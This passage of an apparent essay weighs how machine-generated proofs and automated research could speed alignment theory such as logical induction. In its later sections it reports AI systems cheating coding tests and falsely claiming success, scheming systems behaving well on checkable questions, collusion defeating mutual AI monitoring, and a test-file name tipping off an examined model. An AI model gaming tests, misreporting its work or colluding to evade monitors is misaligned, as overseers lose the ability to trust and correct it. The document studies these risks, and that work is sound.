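A funder could arrange a better comparison by giving some groups of theorists more mathematicians and giving other groups, at the same time and cost, engineers who try to turn each theorem into an experiment as early as possible. A natural first experiment would be the market of simple traders that Garrabrant and colleagues suggested in 2016. After several years, the funder could count the directions each group had dropped, record the reasons, and count how many of its results independent teams had used. If the groups with engineers dropped bad directions sooner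 and had more of their results adopted, slow feedback about relevance would explain the pace of research better than a shortage of people. If the groups with more mathematicians did better, the shortage would be the more likely explanation.

Such a comparison could show which kind of help makes theorists more productive by current standards. Adoption by other teams is a better sign of usefulness than a count of theorems, but those teams could be mistaken about what advanced AI will need. The funder would be relying on a proxy for relevance to find out how much the lack of a direct check slows research.

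## What happens when machines can produce and check proofs

In the autumn of 2026, mathematical proofs became much easier to produce and check, which gives a rough test of what limits theoretical research on alignment. If finding and checking proofs was the main obstacle in agent foundations, the field should now progress much faster. If the main obstacle was that nobody knew which theorems would help, researchers should prove many more theorems, but few that anyone uses.

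### Hundreds of proofs at once

According to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, the company began training a new internal model on 28 August 2026. By 21 September the model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow, and more than 100 other long-standing open problems. On 6 October OpenAI published 722 of the model's manuscripts, grouped into 372 families. Each family contains a main result and sometimes its consequences or alternative proofs.

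OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems. *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026) reports that the prompt asked for a full solution even if a problem was open, and that each solution took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro on average. *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* (International Business Times) reports that the company published the results it considered significant enough. OpenAI has not said which problems were too hard. The ratio of 372 to 4,000, about 9%, is therefore only a rough guide to how often the model succeeds.

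The low cost is also OpenAI's own claim. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* quotes the mathematician Andrew Sutherland, who would treat any claim that a single agent solved a problem in one attempt as unverified until other people can use the model and repeat the result. A reader can check a proof without knowing where it came from, but can't check how much work it took to produce.

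Formal checking lagged behind, with Lean proofs for 127 of the 372 solved problems at release, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026). A later count in Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) found Lean proofs for about 42% of the main results. On 7 October OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others. thezvi points out that the withdrawn manuscripts came from a group without Lean proofs. OpenAI's staff had helped write the manuscripts and formalise the proofs for ten earlier results, described in the company's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, but doing this for hundreds of results is much harder.

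Even when a result has a Lean proof, readers can be unsure what Lean has verified. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge compared the Lean proof of the Navier–Stokes result with the accompanying paper and found that they do not correspond. Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). If so, the theorem still holds, but readers of the paper are learning an argument that Lean has not checked.

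On 26 October OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, a framework behind much of particle physics, exists in the mathematical sense. The proof is 1,147 pages long, and the company has not published it. A committee of five physicists wants to be convinced it is correct before releasing it. Checking proofs can evidently become slow again when machines write them faster than people can read them. But there is a fairly clear remedy, which is to publish the proof and translate it into Lean. The AI systems that write such proofs may be able to do much of the translating.

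### Whether solved problems are progress

OpenAI consulted AGMAI, an unpaid, independent advisory group of nine mathematicians, including Timothy Gowers and Edward Witten, on how to release the results. Reports conflict on whether the group confirmed them. Engadget says it did, but according to International Business Times, the group said only that the results include solutions to "hundreds" of open questions, and did not endorse them. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (2026) reports that the group described the release as the start of a process, which fits the second account better.

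Some of the results impressed experts. The Riemann hypothesis implies that the zeta function is never zero at points whose real part is greater than 1/2. One of the manuscripts contains a claimed proof of this for real parts greater than 7/8. Earlier results had ruled out zeros only in a region that keeps getting thinner farther from the real axis. The mathematician Alex Kontorovich said a person who had proved this would get a Fields Medal, "no questions asked". Another result is a method for multiplying large tables of numbers that is faster in principle, though nobody has yet found a case where it is faster in practice.

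Other results seem less original once specialists have read them. Scientific American describes a theorem from GPT-6 Astra, a model OpenAI released in September, whose key step combined ideas from two papers published in 2016 and 2019. Andreas Thom, who co-wrote the later paper, called the result "creative and at the same time elementary". Specialists had to know the literature to recognize the earlier ideas, but a proof checker would accept the theorem whether its key step was completely new or drew on earlier work.

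The Association for Human Mathematics, whose members pledge not to publish AI-generated mathematical writing, denied that the October release advances mathematics at all, according to The Indian Express' *‘Mathematicians did not ask for this’*. Mint's *OpenAI vs Mathematicians* reports that leading mathematicians wrote in a September open letter that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding, and that mass-producing true-or-false answers could destroy fertile ground.

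These mathematicians can accept that every proof is correct, because their complaint is about what proofs are for. Likewise, one hope for logical induction was that it would remove confusion about what good reasoning is, and a proof that nobody understands cannot do that. For most readers of Garrabrant and colleagues, the useful part was probably the idea that no efficient trader should be able to win an unlimited amount from a reasoner. If a machine had produced the theorem as several hundred pages of Lean code, somebody would still have had to extract that idea.

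Mathematicians have an advantage over researchers in agent foundations because they largely agreed on which problems were important before anyone solved them. thezvi cites a ranking, Proof of Atlas, according to which the release settles 90 of the 500 most important open problems in mathematics. No such agreement exists about MIRI's problems. Open Philanthropy's advisers doubted in 2016 that solving them would be crucial, and a machine that solved them all would not have resolved that doubt.

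### Machine proofs in agent foundations

The October release includes results in mathematical logic, so there is no obvious reason similar systems should fail on theorems about logical inductors. A proof checker has already verified some related theory. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) studies programs that read each other's code before playing the Prisoner's Dilemma, like the FairBots that cooperate by way of Löb's theorem.

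One of their programs, DupocBot, defects unless it finds a proof, of at most k symbols, that its opponent will cooperate. Another, CupodBot, cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect. How the two play against each other was an open problem, because each one's move depends on what it can prove about the other's. Duclaux and colleagues solved it and wrote their whole framework in Lean. Lean has therefore checked every outcome they report, except for a few that depend on an unanswered question about the lengths of proofs. For those, it has checked that dependence. They used generative AI tools, and Levine mentions an automated pipeline that writes the proofs of cooperation for pairs of programs.

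Duclaux and colleagues study these games because some plans for safe AI rely on AI systems checking one another, which fails if the systems collude. They model collusion as mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In their experiments, programs with more information about each other cooperated more, which suggests that designers should control how much information such systems can get about one another. This advice is more definite than any yet drawn from logical induction. But it applies to real AI systems only if collusion between neural networks resembles cooperation between programs that search for proofs, which Lean cannot check.

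Levine has also published a list of open problems for mathematicians who want to help with AI safety, and some are well suited to a machine. One asks for a version of Löb's theorem that bounds proof length: if a proof system has a k-symbol proof of "if φ is provable, then φ is true", how many symbols can the shortest proof of φ require? The problem is precisely stated, its answer can be checked, and nobody needs to think about AI to work on it. An explicit answer could show how long FairBots with limited computing time must search before they cooperate.

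Logical induction also has open problems of this kind, including the trade-off between an inductor's daily running time and how soon its prices settle, and Demski's unpublished result about the weak and original criteria. A good theorem prover might resolve either in an afternoon once someone has stated it exactly.

The history of logical induction gives a rough idea of how much time this would save. The report came out 33 months after Garrabrant described his first method to Demski. If a machine had found the counterexamples, passed the Benford test and drafted the paper within days, the researchers could have saved more than a year. They would still have needed most of the remaining time to choose the right goal and then have the idea.

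Perhaps a machine could have had Garrabrant's idea too. Scientific American attributes several recent AI results to superhuman patience in assembling pieces from the literature, and his idea also combined older pieces: betting arguments from the 1930s and limits on computing time. But someone would first have had to ask for that combination, just as people gave the model the October problems it solved.

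Quick machine proofs would also help with adequacy, which was the hardest part of the work before 2016. A machine could take a new definition of good reasoning and try to prove or refute that it meets each of the seventeen requirements that Garrabrant and colleagues collected. Researchers could then discard a bad definition the same day instead of months later. They would still have to write the list of requirements and decide which one to drop when a proof shows that some of them conflict, as Sawin and Demski's did.

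However, faster work in agent foundations would not prove that correctness had been the limit, because capable machines also relieve the shortage of researchers. A machine that can discuss half-finished ideas at any hour might have helped Garrabrant as much as one that proves theorems. Distinguishing these explanations would require knowing what researchers use the machines for and which uses save them the most time. It is also too early to look for the effect, because OpenAI published the manuscripts only a few weeks ago and had not released its strongest mathematical model at that point.

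### Carlsmith's three kinds of research

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues in his essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?* that people are too slow and too few to do all the necessary alignment research if AI systems improve quickly. He is fairly hopeful about handing it to AI, but he thinks some kinds of research are much harder to evaluate than others. He divides research into three kinds according to how people judge the results.

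In what Carlsmith calls "number-go-up" research, which includes much of the work on making AI systems more capable, people mainly ask whether a precise measurement improved. In normal science, they ask whether a result is interesting, whether a hypothesis fits the data, or whether a calculation is right. He includes mathematics and logic in normal science because they have strong, well-established methods of evaluation. In conceptual research, people can't rely mainly on experiments or formal methods, so they have to rely on thinking about the question. His examples are philosophy, futurism and some political debate, where he considers humanity's record of reaching agreement much weaker.

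Logical induction belongs to two of these kinds. The existence proof is normal science, and a referee or a proof checker can evaluate it. Its relevance to alignment is a conceptual question, at least until someone builds an experiment on it. Whether the criterion is adequate is also largely conceptual, since no formal method can determine which of two conflicting requirements to keep. None of it is number-go-up research, because the criterion doesn't define a score that would be higher for a better reasoner after a given number of days. Sorting whole projects into Carlsmith's categories would hide these differences. A team could truthfully report that machines had verified all its results even though the reason for doing the project was as uncertain as before.

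One might object that what matters is how easy a claim is to verify, not what kind of research it comes from. Some conceptual mistakes are easy to spot, for example when an argument's conclusion contradicts its own premise. And the unpublished proof about Yang–Mills theory has been hard to verify, even though it is mathematics. Bowkis and colleagues allow for this. They count recognising a bus in a picture as a fuzzy task because it is hard to say exactly what makes the answer right, yet people can judge it at a glance.

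The objection is a good reason to divide work by how hard it is to verify rather than by academic subject. It makes little difference to logical induction, whose relevance is hard to verify under either scheme. Carlsmith's categories also help explain why its relevance is hard to verify. A long proof is hard to check because of its length, so more readers or a faster computer will help. But more readers may not settle a disagreement about whether real AI systems will reason like a market of traders, because they may disagree too.

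Carlsmith leaves room for machines to do conceptual research, but he wants them to do a great deal of empirical work first, including work on how to evaluate conceptual research. People can evaluate research by examining it directly, possibly with help from other AI systems. He doubts that this will always be enough. For example, he finds it hard to see how such help would let average crowd workers evaluate new research in string theory. People can also examine the process that produced the research. If an AI system judges well on questions where they can check the answers, and they understand how its behaviour carries over to harder questions, they have some reason to trust it there.

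For logical induction, this might mean testing an AI system's judgement on older theories. Researchers could ask it which theories of the 1960s would later be useful to engineers, then compare its answers with what happened. A system trained on modern text already knows what happened. Researchers could train one only on text from before 1965, but they would then have to assume that good judgement about that period carries over to alignment, and whether it does is again a conceptual question. Carlsmith also warns that the approach requires detecting or preventing scheming, since a system that secretly pursued its own ends could behave well on the questions people can check.

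### Errors that reviewers do not notice

Bowkis and colleagues argue that automated alignment research could go badly wrong even without scheming. They imagine a series of AI systems, each helping people study the next. At every stage, people and machines combine their evidence into an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the next system is not scheming. If the probability is high enough, the next system goes into use and joins the research. The danger is that the assessment looks convincing but contains errors nobody has noticed.

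They expect people to find such errors harder to spot in machine-made research than in human research. One reason is that people train AI systems to produce work that human judges approve of. If the judges reliably notice faulty algebra but rarely notice inflated claims about what a theorem is good for, training will remove the former and leave the latter. Machines may also make mistakes no person would think to look for. For example, an AI system doing research might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the system under examination that it is being tested.

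AI systems already misreport their work when a task is too hard. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' own figures for impossible coding tasks, on which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29% of samples. They also mention convincing but false mathematical proofs. A proof checker is an excellent defence against false proofs, provided the formal statement is the right one, but it does not protect against exaggerated claims about how a true theorem can be used.

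Evidence from several tests is also hard to combine. Suppose five tests would each miss a dangerous system 20% of the time. The chance that all five miss it is 0.2^5, or about 1 in 3,000, if their errors are independent, but 20% if they share the same blind spot. AI researchers with the same training are likely to share blind spots, as a commenter suspected Open Philanthropy's four advisers did. They can also produce so many results that people lose track of which ones depend on the same assumption.

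The same problem arises when a judge breaks the question of relevance into steps, which is the obvious way to make it easier. The hope that engineers will approximate logical induction had five steps. If the judge gives each step an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, the whole chain has a 33% chance. If the judge is slightly too fond of theory, and the right figure for each step is 60%, the chain has only an 8% chance. No single estimate looks unreasonable, but the errors are all in the same direction. Bowkis and colleagues consider splitting hard judgements into easier ones a leading candidate for supervising this kind of work, and they think correlated errors are one of the main problems that existing methods have not solved.

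In the later stages they sketch, machines propose new research directions while people evaluate the output and allocate resources, as a funding body does. Open Philanthropy was in this position in 2016 and found even five results hard to judge. A thousand machine-written theories of good reasoning, each with a valid Lean proof, would be much harder to judge.

*Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck* argues that institutions are the main limit on alignment research. It disputes the claim that only a lack of capability holds the research back, and that progress will therefore keep pace with the risks as AI systems improve. Some forecasters who accept that claim expect most alignment work to happen within a critical period of 6 to 12 months. If the paper is right, that may be too little time to build the institutions.

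Events in mathematics give this some support. In October 2026 mathematicians had more new proofs than they could read, and lacked agreed ways to publish them, credit earlier work and decide which deserved attention. OpenAI responded by consulting an advisory group and promising to pay for workshops and conferences. But mathematics already had journals, professional societies and thousands of experts. Agent foundations has very few of these, so a similar flood of results would probably overwhelm it sooner. Better institutions could also organise a dispute about relevance without settling it, as happened with the 2016 review.

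### Choosing what to measure

Some automated alignment research avoids much of this because it has a measurable target, such as reducing the ten alignment failures in the 2026 study of automated researchers. If a method reduces a failure on new test problems, nobody has to argue about whether it worked on that test. This is number-go-up research in Carlsmith's sense, and the complaint that alignment work never produces a score doesn't apply to it.

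When research has a measurable target, a computer can answer part of the question of relevance overnight by checking whether an idea lowers the score. People still have to judge whether a lower score means a safer system, and whether these ten failures are the ones that matter. They can make that judgement once for thousands of experiments, whereas a theorist without a target has to defend the relevance of each theorem separately. But a mistake in choosing the target affects all of those experiments.

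Levine gives an example of how this can happen even in pure mathematics, in which a tool for proving inequalities is scored by the share of benchmark problems it proves. The tool may return a correct formal proof of a weaker statement than the mathematician wanted, because nobody defined the task carefully enough. It may also score well because the benchmark is full of short, routine problems, then fail on the one difficult inequality the mathematician needs. Better proof search corrects neither fault. Someone has to notice the fault while using the tool, then change the definition or the benchmark. This takes an afternoon for an inequality, but with a very capable AI system, people could first discover that a benchmark is bad when the harm it was supposed to prevent occurs.

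Logical induction could also have a measurable target if someone ran the experiment with a market of simple traders. Writing the code is a well-defined task, so AI systems could probably now run hundreds of versions. Running them would be a better use of AI labour than proving another hundred theorems about logical inductors, because a clear failure would count against one of the main hopes for the result. A success would show that fast approximations are possible, but people would still have to decide whether contradictory prices resemble any fault that makes advanced AI dangerous.

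Targets of this kind favour failures that somebody has already described, because a benchmark cannot include a failure until someone has thought of it or seen it happen. Soares and Fallenstein wanted a general theory partly because they feared failures that nobody had foreseen, like the circuit that turned its own tracks into a radio. Theory might help with such failures, but researchers cannot use the existing benchmarks to find out whether a particular theory does.
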